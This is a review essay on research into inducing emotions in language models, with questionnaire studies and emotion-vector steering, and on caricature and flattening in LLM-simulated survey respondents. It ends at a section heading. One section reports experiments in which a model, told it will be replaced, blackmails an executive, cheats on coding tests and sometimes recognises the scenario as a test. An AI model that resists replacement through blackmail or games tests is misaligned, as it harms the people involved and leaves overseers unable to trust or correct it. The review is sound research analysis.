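Most later work builds on an experiment by Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*. They used the STICSA, an anxiety questionnaire with 21 items, such as "I feel agonized over my problems", and four possible answers, from "almost never" to "almost always". They presented each item in a separate prompt and tried all 24 orders of the answers and a reworded version of every item. They kept a model only if the variance of its average score across orders was below 0.4 and its answers to the original and reworded items correlated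 above 0.5.

Six of the 12 models passed: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Google's PaLM 2 and Falcon-40B-Instruct. The standard was lenient, since a variance of 0.4 means a standard deviation of 0.63 on a four-point scale. Falcon passed with a variance of 0.39 and a correlation of 0.51.

For the induction, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote texts of about 100 words about something that made them anxious. The neutral texts stated a fact, such as who invented the chocolate chip cookie. The researchers put one of these texts before each questionnaire item. All six models had higher anxiety scores after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones. GPT-3 and Falcon, which had the weakest reliability figures, already scored above 3 out of 4 with no text, and the anxious texts did not raise their scores further.

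Coda-Forno and colleagues used the version of the STICSA about how people feel in general, not the one about how they feel at the moment. A paragraph about a worry should have little effect on how often a person reports feeling anxious in general. The higher scores suggest that the models' answers depended on the preceding text rather than on a lasting trait.

The second part of the study tested whether the texts affected anything besides the model's answers to the questionnaire. It used short, ambiguous stories, such as one about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi on a phone. The model was asked who was uncomfortable with the phone, and the right answer was that there wasn't enough information to tell. The test had 150 questions, 30 each on age, gender, nationality, social class and race. The researchers also added 30 anxious texts of varying strength.

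Biased answers were more likely after an anxious or neutral text than after no text. In a logistic regression that held the anxiety score constant, anxious texts multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 1.9 (coefficient 0.62) and neutral texts by about 2.0 (coefficient 0.71), and the difference between them was not significant. Each unit of the anxiety score multiplied the odds by a further 1.08 (coefficient 0.08, p = 0.02). So most of the increase came from having any text before the question, including a neutral one about cookies.

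Coda-Forno and colleagues emphasise the smaller effect and conclude that more anxiety-inducing texts produce more bias. Bias rose with the anxiety score in four of the six models. The exceptions were GPT-4, whose developers had accidentally included the bias test in its training data, and Claude 1, for which the researchers suspect the same. The researchers also report that the link held among the neutral texts alone. These texts state encyclopaedic facts, which probably don't differ enough in how frightening they are to explain the link, so the anxiety score may partly reflect something else, such as how easily any text sways the answers.

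Choosing either the grandfather or the grandson counted as biased, so the score measures how often a model names somebody, whether or not the choice fits a stereotype. Both kinds of text consisted of a request and a confident reply. That example alone could make a model less likely to answer "cannot be determined" and so raise its score, whatever the emotion.

### Trauma narratives and relaxation exercises

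*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) used longer texts and the state scale of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a questionnaire about how the respondent feels right now. The scale has 20 items, each rated from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80. In people, a total of 37 or less indicates little or no anxiety, and 45 or more indicates high anxiety.

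GPT-4, the only model tested, answered the items in three conditions: with no added text, after one of five first-person trauma narratives of about 300 words, and after a narrative followed by one of five relaxation exercises of similar length.

| Condition | Average anxiety score | Range of averages across texts |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 30.8 | – |
| Trauma narrative | 67.8 | 61.6 (car accident) to 77.2 (military) |
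| Narrative, then relaxation exercise | 44.4 | 35.6 (exercise written for chatbots) to 54.0 (winter scene) |

A control text about two-chamber legislatures raised the score less than any of the narratives, and a passage from a vacuum cleaner manual lowered it less than any of the exercises. These controls were about as long as the emotional texts, so length alone can't explain the results. But they were far less vivid, so an equally gripping account of a happy event would have been a stricter control.

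Response bias can't explain a score of 67.8 either, assuming the researchers used standard scoring. According to *Impact of COVID-19 on Mental Health of Chinese Residents*, which used the same inventory, ten of the state items describe negative feelings and ten describe positive ones. Standard scoring reverses the positive items, so a respondent who gives the same answer to everything scores 50.

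Ben-Zion and colleagues measured only how the narratives changed GPT-4's answers to the questionnaire. They still propose relaxation texts as an easy way to reduce the biases associated with anxiety, and they rely on Coda-Forno and colleagues for the link between anxiety and bias. But in Coda-Forno and colleagues' study, neutral texts raised bias as much as anxious ones. Adding a 300-word relaxation exercise could therefore lower the anxiety score and leave the bias unchanged, or even increase it.

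### Three explanations of a higher score

The simplest explanation is that the model continues the tone of the text. Reading 300 words about an ambush makes "very much so" a more probable response to "I am tense", just as one gloomy sentence makes another more probable.

A second possibility is that the model answers as the person in the text. The narratives and the questionnaire items are both written in the first person. A model that treats the "I" in both as the same speaker will answer as a soldier who has just survived an ambush. The score may then accurately predict the soldier's answers without describing the model's usual behaviour.

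The third explanation is that the text changes something inside the model that also affects unrelated behaviour, much as a frightening film might make someone drive more cautiously on the way home. This is the explanation that would matter most to a company whose chatbot talks to distressed users all day.

Role-play can produce anxious language. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* instructed GPT-4 to mimic either an anxious or a non-anxious state while chatting with people. The anxious version wrote many more negative messages (an effect size of 1.58 standard deviations) and far fewer positive ones.

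*MindShift* shows that role-play can also produce a consistent clinical profile. It combined 100 short persona descriptions with sentences meant to lower a trait, raise it slightly or raise it strongly. The sentences covered 15 scales, including anxiety and depression. The models then judged true-or-false statements from the MMPI, which has validity scales to detect people who deny ordinary faults, endorse very rare symptoms, answer defensively or say "true" to everything. The researchers excluded Falcon-7B Instruct because it answered "true" to 96% of the items.

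The validity scales can screen out such models, but not a model that plays a role convincingly. The scores also have no clinical meaning because the researchers standardised them against other language models, so a score of 50 is the average for the models and personas in the study.

*MindShift* includes one comparison with behaviour. Models answered general-knowledge questions after four requests ranging from very polite to rude. On one of two question sets, models with higher depression scores changed their answers more often between requests (a rank correlation of 0.78). The published p-values imply that this correlation was calculated from only about 11 models, and the study examined many scales, so it could easily be due to chance. It could also arise if weaker models both score higher on depression and answer less consistently.

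Different controls would help to separate the explanations:

| Control | If the model continues the tone | If it plays the speaker | If an internal state spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the same story about somebody else | Score still rises | Score rises much less | Score may still rise |
| Give a task unrelated to the emotion | Little or no change | Change where that speaker would act differently | Change whoever the model is playing |
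| Suppress the internal representation of the emotion during that task | No change to remove | Change may disappear | Change disappears |

Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest changing who describes the emotion. The anxious texts in their study and in Ben-Zion and colleagues' study were in the first person, so neither study can distinguish between the first two explanations.

### Emotional texts before other tasks

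In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six sets, including school mathematics and medical exams. They tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 at temperature zero. Accuracy hardly changed in most cases, and the effects varied most on questions about social situations. Strengthening the wording, from "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid", made only a modest difference on the medical questions. Sentences written by people and by GPT-4o gave similar results.

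The result is evidence against a large, general effect of emotional wording. However, the sentences expressed the user's feelings and were not designed to induce an emotion in the model. Accuracy may also be a poor measure of an induced emotion, because a person in a bad mood can usually still do school arithmetic.

*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) found a clearer effect in a study of advice. It measured how strongly six commercial models endorsed a premature decision, in 324 conversations based on three scenarios. Endorsement averaged 18.6 points after a neutral conversation and 31.5 after one whose emotional context was distress, a difference of about half a standard deviation. It averaged 12.2 in a "cold" condition, included to check the effect of conversation length.

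The study attributes the effect mainly to emotion, because the difference between the cold and neutral conditions was not significant (p = 0.083). That difference was still half as large as the effect of distress, so conversation length may matter too. Advice is also closely related to the user's emotion. A model trained to be supportive may agree with a distressed person because agreement seems kind, even if the model is not in an anxious state.

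Ho and colleagues came closest to fully replicating a human experiment. They had each model imagine and describe a scene that would produce happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, without naming the emotion, and kept the scene in the conversation. To check that the induction had worked, they had the model rate the emotion from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to highly activated. The ratings were roughly as expected for the four emotions, but two of the six models confused anger with sadness, so the researchers left them out of the main experiment.

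The models then played 100 rounds of the Iowa Gambling Task. A model needs a program to supply the results of earlier rounds, and Ho and colleagues tried three designs. Models learned at close to human speed with the design that had them write themselves short notes on strategy. The induced emotions had no significant effect on average, whereas de Vries and colleagues had found that mood changed how people learned.

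Anger had effects in some combinations of model and program. With the simplest program, it made Qwen2.5-7B settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier (p = 0.0003) but GPT-oss-20b settle later. With the note-writing program, anger made GPT-oss-20b slower to abandon bad decks after a poor start. Anger had no significant effect on the quality of choices in rounds 21 to 40 in any combination.

Each condition had only 18 games, so a comparison within one model and program would reliably detect only an effect of nearly a full standard deviation, and smaller effects may exist. The same models easily passed the manipulation check, but that check had them rate the emotion that the scene expressed. A model could pass by reading the scene correctly, whether or not the scene would affect its play. A successful check is therefore no evidence that simulated sad or happy people will make decisions as real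 ones do.

### Changing the emotion inside the model

A more direct test leaves the prompt alone and changes the model's internal activity. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They averaged the internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions, which left a direction, or vector, for each one. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral dialogues.

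The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says they took a painkiller and feel great. When the researchers changed the stated dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, activity along the "terrified" vector rose.

The researchers then added or subtracted a vector from the model's activity while it worked. In one scenario, the model is a company's email assistant and learns that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it has to write code that passes tests no honest solution can pass, and the researchers counted how often it cheated. The table gives results for vectors scaled to 5% of the activity's typical size.

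| Change to the model's activity | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on one coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" or more "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% when "desperate" was strongly suppressed to about 70% when it was strongly increased. The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test.

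The coding result is the best evidence that emotion affects more than tone. When the researchers increased the "desperate" vector, the model cheated more often, but its text showed no desperation. The internal change therefore affected a decision without first producing emotional words that the model could continue. Vectors for different emotions also had different effects, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the results.

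Bad moods did not consistently cause bad behaviour. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Adding a little "angry" made it more common, but adding a lot led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which lost it its leverage. Reducing "nervous" made blackmail more common, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts. Something close to anxiety seems to have held the model back here, which is a reason not to generalise from Coda-Forno and colleagues' findings.

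Other interpretability studies mostly show effects on emotional expression. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found emotion directions that were consistent across layers and languages, and used them to shift the emotion of a text. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) pushed nine small models towards emotions such as "calm" and "hostile". All nine shifted the expected way, but the reported changes are in internal activity along the emotion directions. Measuring these changes is closer to checking that the steering worked than to testing whether it affects unrelated behaviour.

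### Whose emotion is it?

The experiments on Claude support an internal cause of behaviour, but they don't rule out role-play. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses the same emotion vectors for the user, the assistant and fictional characters. They think the model learned these representations in pretraining, where predicting what a character does next often depends on knowing how the character feels. The assistant is another character the model writes, so playing a desperate character and being in an internal state that makes cheating more likely may be the same process.

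Unlike a human mood, the vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words. The researchers found no convincing sign of a signal that stays active throughout a conversation. They also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hid it. It did well on similar dialogues but, on ordinary documents, responded to passages with little emotional content.

An earlier emotion can still affect later text. The researchers wrote two messages about an anniversary party, identical except that the marriage was going "really good" in one and "really hard" in the other. The difference in "happy" activity peaked near the start of the shared text about the party, continued at a low level through the rest of it and was still very clear just before the reply. A language model can use earlier words whenever it produces a new one, so it could recreate an emotion at each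 step without storing it between steps.

These findings concern how the representations affect the model's output. Sofroniew and colleagues call the resulting patterns "functional emotions" and make no claim that the model feels anything. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "state anxiety" as a metaphor for GPT-4's questionnaire answers. A high score can't show whether a model feels anxious, because a model trained on human descriptions of fear could produce that score with or without any experience.

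Even the functional question is only partly answered, because Ben-Zion and colleagues used emotional texts but measured no other behaviour, while Sofroniew and colleagues changed behaviour by adding the emotion artificially. An experiment could combine the two approaches by giving a model either a trauma narrative or an equally vivid happy story, then a coding task that it could pass by cheating. If the model cheated more after the trauma narrative, the researchers could repeat the task with the narrative still in the prompt and the "desperate" vector suppressed. If cheating then fell to its normal rate, this would show that the text had affected the decision through that representation. Telling the story about a stranger would test whether the effect depends on the model taking the narrator's role.

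## Do simulated people turn into caricatures?

When a language model is asked to write as a particular kind of person, it can focus on the person's description instead of the topic. Researchers asked GPT-4 for forum comments about computers and electronics, and it wrote about computers when simulating "a person" but mainly about identity and LGBTQ+ activism when simulating "a nonbinary person".

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, call a text like this a caricature. A simulated text counts as one if it meets two conditions. The first is individuation, which means that a reader could tell it from the text of an unspecified person. The second is exaggeration, which means that it overstates what is typical of the persona at the expense of responding to the topic. Individuation alone is harmless, since a pensioner and a student should write differently about pensions.

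### How to measure a caricature

The name CoMPosT stands for context, model, persona and topic. Cheng and colleagues keep the context and the model the same and generate three sets of 100 texts:

- the simulation itself, such as a nonbinary person's comment on computers
- a default-persona text, with the topic but only "a person" as the writer
- a default-topic text, with the persona but no topic.

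To measure individuation, they convert every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They train a classifier on 80% of the texts to tell the simulation from the default-persona text, then test it on the other 20%. If its accuracy is no better than chance, which is 50%, the simulation can't be a caricature and they stop there.

Exaggeration takes more work. The researchers find the words that are significantly more common in the default-topic text than in the default-persona text, and the reverse. The average embedding of the persona words minus the average embedding of the topic words gives an axis that runs from topic to persona. Let c be the average cosine similarity between a set of texts and this axis, so that a higher c means more persona and less topic. Then

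exaggeration = (c_simulation − c_default persona) / (c_default topic − c_default persona).

The score is 0 if the simulation is as topical as an unspecified person's comment, and 1 if it reads like the persona with no topic. Suppose c is −0.2 for the default-topic text, 0.3 for the default-persona text and 0.1 for the simulation. The score is (0.1 + 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, so the simulation is more than halfway to the pure persona.

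GPT-4 wrote forum comments as 15 personas on 30 subjects, each in a general and a specific version, such as "cars" and "overcoming fear of driving". It also answered 30 contentious survey questions in interview form. The classifier could tell every persona from "a person" better than chance, and in the interviews its average accuracy was above 95% for every persona. Since nearly all the simulations showed individuation, the caricatures had to be identified by their exaggeration scores.

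General, uncontroversial topics produced the highest scores. The top five were health, philosophy and religion, education and communications, relationships, and finance and business. This is probably because a single word like "health" gives the model little to respond to, so it draws mostly on the persona. In the forum, the most exaggerated personas were nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative, while "man" and "woman" were among the least exaggerated.

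A low caricature score doesn't rule out stereotypes. Simulated women had low scores, but when GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no assigned topic, one comment praised a new vacuum cleaner that had made her cleaning routine easier. The score only measures the balance between the topic and the writer's identity, so a comment can be full of clichés about the writer and still score low if it also stays on its topic.

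The method also uses no human texts, so the score can't show whether a model exaggerates a real difference. Real nonbinary people, for example, may mention their identity more often than others do when they write about computers. To check for exaggeration, researchers have to compare the model's texts with ones written by people.

### Between groups and within them

Survey answers make that comparison easier, because the variation in a set of answers splits exactly into two parts:

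total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups (for groups of equal size).

Eta squared (η²) is the share of the total that lies between groups. It is 0 if group membership doesn't help predict the answer and 1 if it completely determines the answer. In the invented data below, two groups of four people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5, and two models simulate them.

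| Answers | Group A | Group B | Gap between averages | Variance between | Variance within | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 17% |
| Model 1 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Model 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 33% |

Model 1 doubles the gap between the groups (exaggeration) and loses more than half of the variety within them (flattening). Its total variance is 1.5, the same as for real people, so you wouldn't detect either problem by checking only the overall spread of answers.

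Model 2 makes the groups more alike than they are (flattening between groups), but its η² is still twice the human figure because it reduces the variety within each group even more. An η² above the human figure therefore means that group membership predicts the simulated answers too well, not necessarily that the model exaggerates the differences between groups.

### How much does identity explain?

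Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, calculated η² for real and simulated answers to 10 questions from the General Social Survey of Americans and 16 from the World Values Survey, with respondents from 63 countries. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models received a real respondent's demographic profile and predicted that person's answer. The American profiles included political views and party.

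Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The share of real people with "a great deal" of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, so the simulation would show a sharp political divide where there is hardly any. On gender roles, political views explained about 10% of the variation in people and 60% to 69% in models.

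These are the extreme cases. Across all combinations of question and group in the American survey, the median excess over the human η² was 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. Chance could account for a good part of a typical excess, but not for the 67%. Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from the full survey but the models' figures from about 100 profiles per question. If 100 people fall into seven groups that don't really differ, η² still averages 6/99, or about 6%.

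The same problem affects their estimates of the mistakes a marketing team would make. In Sonnet's single answers, the gap between the highest and lowest group was typically 2.3 times the human gap in the American survey and 2.5 times in the international one. Sonnet's answers also put the wrong group at the top in half of the American cases and 72% of the international ones. But the gap between the highest and lowest of several small groups tends to be too wide even in a sample of real people, which would also sometimes put the wrong group at the top. A fairer comparison would have used human samples of the same size.

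Chen and colleagues also found that no model predicted individuals' answers better than a simple lookup table, which returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only matched it. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and the models were right between 17% and 28% of the time. The table had an advantage because the researchers built it from other people's answers to the same questions, which aren't available for a new question.

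### Real people and their simulated counterparts

*Answering the persona, not the person* avoids the small-sample problem by using 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. For each respondent, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini received 31 facts that the person had reported: their country, nine circumstances such as age and health, and 21 ratings of personal values. The models then answered 15 attitude questions that the same person had answered.

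The researchers used regression to predict the real answers from the 31 facts, and did the same separately for the simulated answers. They always tested the predictions on respondents they had left out of the fitting. The table gives the results with the variance of the human answers set to 1.

| Answers | Variance the persona explains | Variance it doesn't explain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
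| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The pattern resembles Model 1 in the invented data. The 31 facts produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. Among simulated people with the same profile, answers varied about a third as much as real people's in Gemini and less than a fifth as much in GPT-5-mini. The study calls this over-determination, because the 31 facts predict the simulated answers much better than they predict real people's.

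The models relied most on facts worded like the question. A rating for "caring for nature" accounted for 62% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change. In people it accounted for 25%, and their country mattered more. When asked whether children should learn obedience, both models gave answers that varied more from the persona alone than the real respondents' answers varied in total.

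GPT-5-mini exaggerated the differences between personas on that question, but with the same profiles it flattened them on interest in politics. It made 89% of its respondents "quite interested", compared with 33% of people, and the persona explained only 0.054 of the variance, compared with 0.208 in people.

Simulated answers to different questions were also too closely related. The study measured this with the participation ratio,

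PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of the 15 answers. If all the answers are unrelated, PR is 15, and if they all rise and fall together, it is 1. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. A few answers from a simulated respondent therefore reveal more about the rest than they would for a person, much as personality traits correlated too strongly when GPT-4 played generic characters.

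One objection is that people answer carelessly or change their minds, which makes them look less predictable than they are. The researchers calculated that more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer would have to be noise to close the gap with GPT-5-mini. Their correction covers noise in the 15 attitude answers but not in the value ratings used to predict them. A person who chose "like me" might have chosen a different rating on another day, whereas a model's answers are based on the rating as given. Even so, if the answers and the ratings both had a reliability of 0.7, the human figure would rise only from 0.192 to roughly 0.39, which is still below GPT-5-mini's uncorrected figure of 0.73, measured as a share of its own variance.

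The value ratings always came last in the profile, directly before the question, which may have given them extra weight. The prompt also told the models to play "a consumer", an odd role for questions about religion and immigration.

Over-determination explains how a simulation can get averages and broad trends right and still be wrong about individuals. The simulated answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the matched people, whereas the regression trained on human answers reached 0.44. Such weak correlations make the simulations a poor basis for digital twins, which are simulated respondents that stand in for particular people.

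### Evidence of flattening

Earlier criticism of simulated respondents was largely that they make people seem too alike. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) uses "flatten" to mean losing the variety within a group, such as the differences between Black and White women that disappear when a model writes as "a woman". The study compared four models, including GPT-4, with 3,200 participants across 16 identities. On free-text questions, the models' answers for a group were less varied than those of its members. This agrees with the small unexplained variance in the European study.

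They trace the loss of variety to how models learn to predict text, which they argue rewards the more likely answer. That explanation seems incomplete. A model trained on prediction does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, including rare ones, so the objective alone shouldn't remove variety. Later training on people's ratings is another plausible cause. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites research in which such training reduced the variety of models' output.

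Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also found a distortion that neither η² nor the exaggeration score would detect. Some participants wrote as themselves, and others wrote as they imagined a member of another group would. For certain groups, the models' texts were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own writing. Writing about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 said it had a different view, "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

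On questions about life with a given identity, 18 of 24 comparisons leaned significantly towards the outsiders for people with impaired vision, 16 for nonbinary people and 23 for White people. Each set of 24 comes from applying six measures to four models, so the comparisons overlap a good deal. The researchers suggest that text naming these identities often comes from outsiders, since White people, for example, seldom mention being White. The effect did not appear in tasks with a narrower range of answers, such as judging whether a message is offensive.

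A finding about differences between groups is harder to reconcile with over-determination. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) simulated respondents to two American surveys, one on economic inequality and one on national identity. From each survey, they selected about 1,300 differences between groups that were statistically reliable among people and at least five percentage points wide. In the median model, the simulated differences were about a fifth as large as the human ones (a ratio of 0.21).

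That figure comes from the condition that gave the models the most information about each person. They received the respondent's demographic record, with 15 fields such as age, race, income and religion, and eight of the person's earlier answers. The researchers used the probability the model assigned to each option instead of sampling one answer. The record did not include political party or ideology in either survey.

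Even a good simulation would have a ratio somewhat below 1, because differences that look large in a sample are overestimates more often than underestimates. A regression given the same information and trained on other respondents' answers reached 0.74 and 0.55 in the two surveys. The median model did far worse, but the models varied widely. On the inequality survey, the ratio was 0.01 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 0.64 for GPT-6.1 Terra and 0.85 for Gemma 4 31B. In all five model families tested at two sizes, the larger model's ratio was closer to 1.

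The models reproduced differences in people's circumstances better than differences in their opinions. On the inequality survey, the median model reproduced 76% of the differences in things like debts and savings, but 22% of those in attitudes. For example, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that the government should not make economic inequality a priority, but seven of the 11 main models put the two groups within five points of each other. Models also reversed some differences. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government is not responsible for providing retirement income, but in seven models atheists were more likely to say so.

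### Why do the studies disagree?

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparisons. Wang, Shan and Ku included only differences that are substantial among people. That would mostly exclude cases where a model invents a divide, as with confidence in banks, which hardly varies with people's politics. Chen and colleagues included such cases. In one, people with different levels of education differed by less than five points in their views on government responsibility, while the simulated gap was 74 points. Chen and colleagues' most striking American examples also depend on political views, which Wang, Shan and Ku's profiles did not include.

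How answers are collected also matters. As with Pilli and Nallur's agents, always taking the most probable answer can turn a slight preference into a unanimous choice. If there are two options and a model gives option A a probability of 55% for one group and 45% for another, a 10-point gap between the groups becomes a 100-point gap. Gemini answered at temperature zero, which comes close to always taking the most probable answer. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, but their prompt asked the model to predict how a specific person would answer, which may also favour the typical answer for the profile.

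Flattened gaps and over-determination can also occur together, as in Model 2. In an experiment by Wang, Shan and Ku, the models relied strongly on the demographic label even when the gaps were small. The researchers gave each simulated respondent a randomly chosen person's demographic record but kept the respondent's own earlier answers. The median model reproduced 36% of the real group differences on the inequality survey when the results were grouped by the record in the prompt, but only 12% when they were grouped by the respondents' true attributes.

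Income is the clearest case. People earning at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own stocks or funds outside a retirement account than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. The simulated gap was 51 points when respondents were grouped by the income stated in the prompt, but only 2 points when they were grouped by their actual income. The eight earlier answers from the real person made almost no difference.

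Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *Cultural Divergence Preservation* that changing only the prompt can shift the same model between making simulated countries too alike and making them too different. They compare each country's distribution of answers with the average over all countries, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They average this over countries and questions, then divide the model's average by the same average for human answers. A result below 100% means the simulated countries are too alike, and above 100% too different.

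Four open models each simulated 300 people per country in three ways. The models answered questions about values for six countries and a personality questionnaire for three.

| What the prompt contained | Differences between countries, as a percentage of the human figure |
|---|---|
| Only the country where the person was born and lives | 184% to 501% |
| A one-line persona expanded into a profile | 44% to 99% |
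| A detailed profile of demographics, beliefs and lifestyle | 14% to 59% |

These percentages make the differences between countries look larger than they are, because the measure grows roughly with the square of each country's deviation from the average. When Chae and colleagues enlarged those deviations by half in the human data, the measure rose to between 231% and 254%. A value of 500% therefore corresponds to countries a little more than twice as far apart as they are in the human data.

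A high figure can also occur because simulated people from the same country answer too much alike. If all the simulated Germans choose 6 and all the simulated Indians choose 7, their distributions don't overlap, and the measure is as high as if they had chosen 1 and 10. This lack of variety is likely with the shortest prompt, because all 300 respondents from a country receive the same text.

The flattening by the detailed profiles also has a simple cause. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that they drew the personal details at random without regard to country, so the simulated Indians and Germans had much the same mix of beliefs and lifestyles. Even so, across the eight combinations of model and questionnaire, these profiles matched each country's real answers with the smallest average error in seven and flattened the differences between countries most in all eight. Someone who chose prompts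 only by how well they matched each country would usually have picked the ones that flattened those differences most.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The simplest remedy is a more specific topic. Cheng and colleagues took health, the most exaggerated topic in their forum test, and wrote related topics at five levels of detail. Caricature scores fell as the topics became more specific. This fits the idea that the model uses the persona to fill in whatever the topic leaves open. But the study tested GPT-4 on free text, and survey questions are already fairly specific, so adding detail would help less in surveys.

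More detailed profiles have had mixed results, and it matters whether the details are true. Wang, Shan and Ku found that the median model reproduced 31% of the group differences on the inequality survey when given four fields from the respondent's own record, and 42% when given 15. With an invented persona, four fields slightly improved the estimates for the whole population, but nine made them worse than using no persona. True details don't always prevent over-determination, since the European study used 31 of them and still found it.

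That study also withheld, for each question, the three facts that had most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers. This roughly halved the variation that the persona explained, but humanlike variety did not replace it. The share of simulated respondents who gave the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%, and the model relied more heavily on some of the remaining facts. In an earlier run that withheld only the most influential fact, the second-ranked fact became the most influential on 13 of the 15 questions.

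Asking the same persona again did little better. GPT-5-mini answered every question three times for 1,000 personas, and the variation between repetitions was 12% of the variation among people that the persona doesn't explain. The missing variety consists of lasting differences between people. If two people with the same profile disagree about immigration, each will probably hold much the same view next week. A model's repeated answers differ randomly, so they don't reproduce this kind of disagreement, and raising the temperature just adds more randomness.

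Some researchers have asked models for probabilities instead of a single answer. In the study by Chen and colleagues, this brought the overall distribution of answers much closer to the human one, but it did not reliably reduce over-determination. The median excess in η² fell from 14 to 5 points for the larger Llama model on the World Values Survey and rose from 8 to 10 points for Sonnet on the American survey.

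Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson replaced identity labels with names, such as "Darnell Pierre" for "a Black man", because online text is more often linked to its author's name than to a stated identity. The answers for Black men and women often moved closer to what members of those groups had written, though not all the way. This method can't help with identities that a name doesn't reveal, such as having impaired vision or being nonbinary, and those were among the groups the models portrayed worst. If the aim is only to collect a wider range of responses, the researchers suggest describing people by their behaviour or political orientation instead of their demographics. But political orientation could produce a different caricature, since political views strongly determined the answers in the American survey.

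Results on larger models are mixed. In tests by Wang, Shan and Ku, larger models flattened group differences less than smaller ones did, but Chen and colleagues found that Sonnet over-determined answers at least as much as the smaller Haiku. These findings can both be true, because a model that treats groups as more different corrects flattening where the real gap is large but creates a false divide where the gap is small.

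Wang, Shan and Ku therefore propose that survey organisations audit a model on questions people have already answered. For each attribute and type of question, the organisations would count the group differences that the model reproduces, misses and reverses. They would then repeat the test with randomly reassigned profiles to see how much of these differences comes from the label alone. The audit doesn't count differences that appear only in the model's answers, so an organisation would also have to check groups whose real answers barely differ. A model that passes may still fail on a new question, where the person's earlier answers could be less informative and the label could have more influence.

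## Can temperature stand in for differences between people?

A language model that gives the same answer a hundred times will often give more varied answers at a higher temperature. Raising the temperature imitates one person who keeps changing their mind rather than many people with steady views, though both can produce varied answers. The setting is easy to change, and the resulting spread can look like a range of opinions. Miotto and colleagues leaned towards treating each temperature as one test subject, and Peereboom and colleagues chose temperatures at random to make GPT models' answers vary.

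### What the setting does

If a model gives option i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T it draws that option with probability

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σₖ pₖ^(1/T).

The formula raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With three options, it works like this:

| Temperature | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.0005 |
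| 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. Near zero, the model always picks the most probable option, and at very high temperatures all the options become almost equally likely. The options always keep the same order of probability, so a higher temperature makes an unpopular option less rare but can't make it the favourite. If the favourite starts out 10,000 times as probable as the runner-up, it is still 100 times as probable at a temperature of 2.

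The formula also applies to every token that isn't an answer. Suppose the three options share 99.9% of the probability, and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. At a temperature of 2, those other tokens would get about 88%, and most responses would be unusable. Real models spread the remainder less evenly, but they have the same problem. Researchers can reduce it by discarding unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

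### Two kinds of variation

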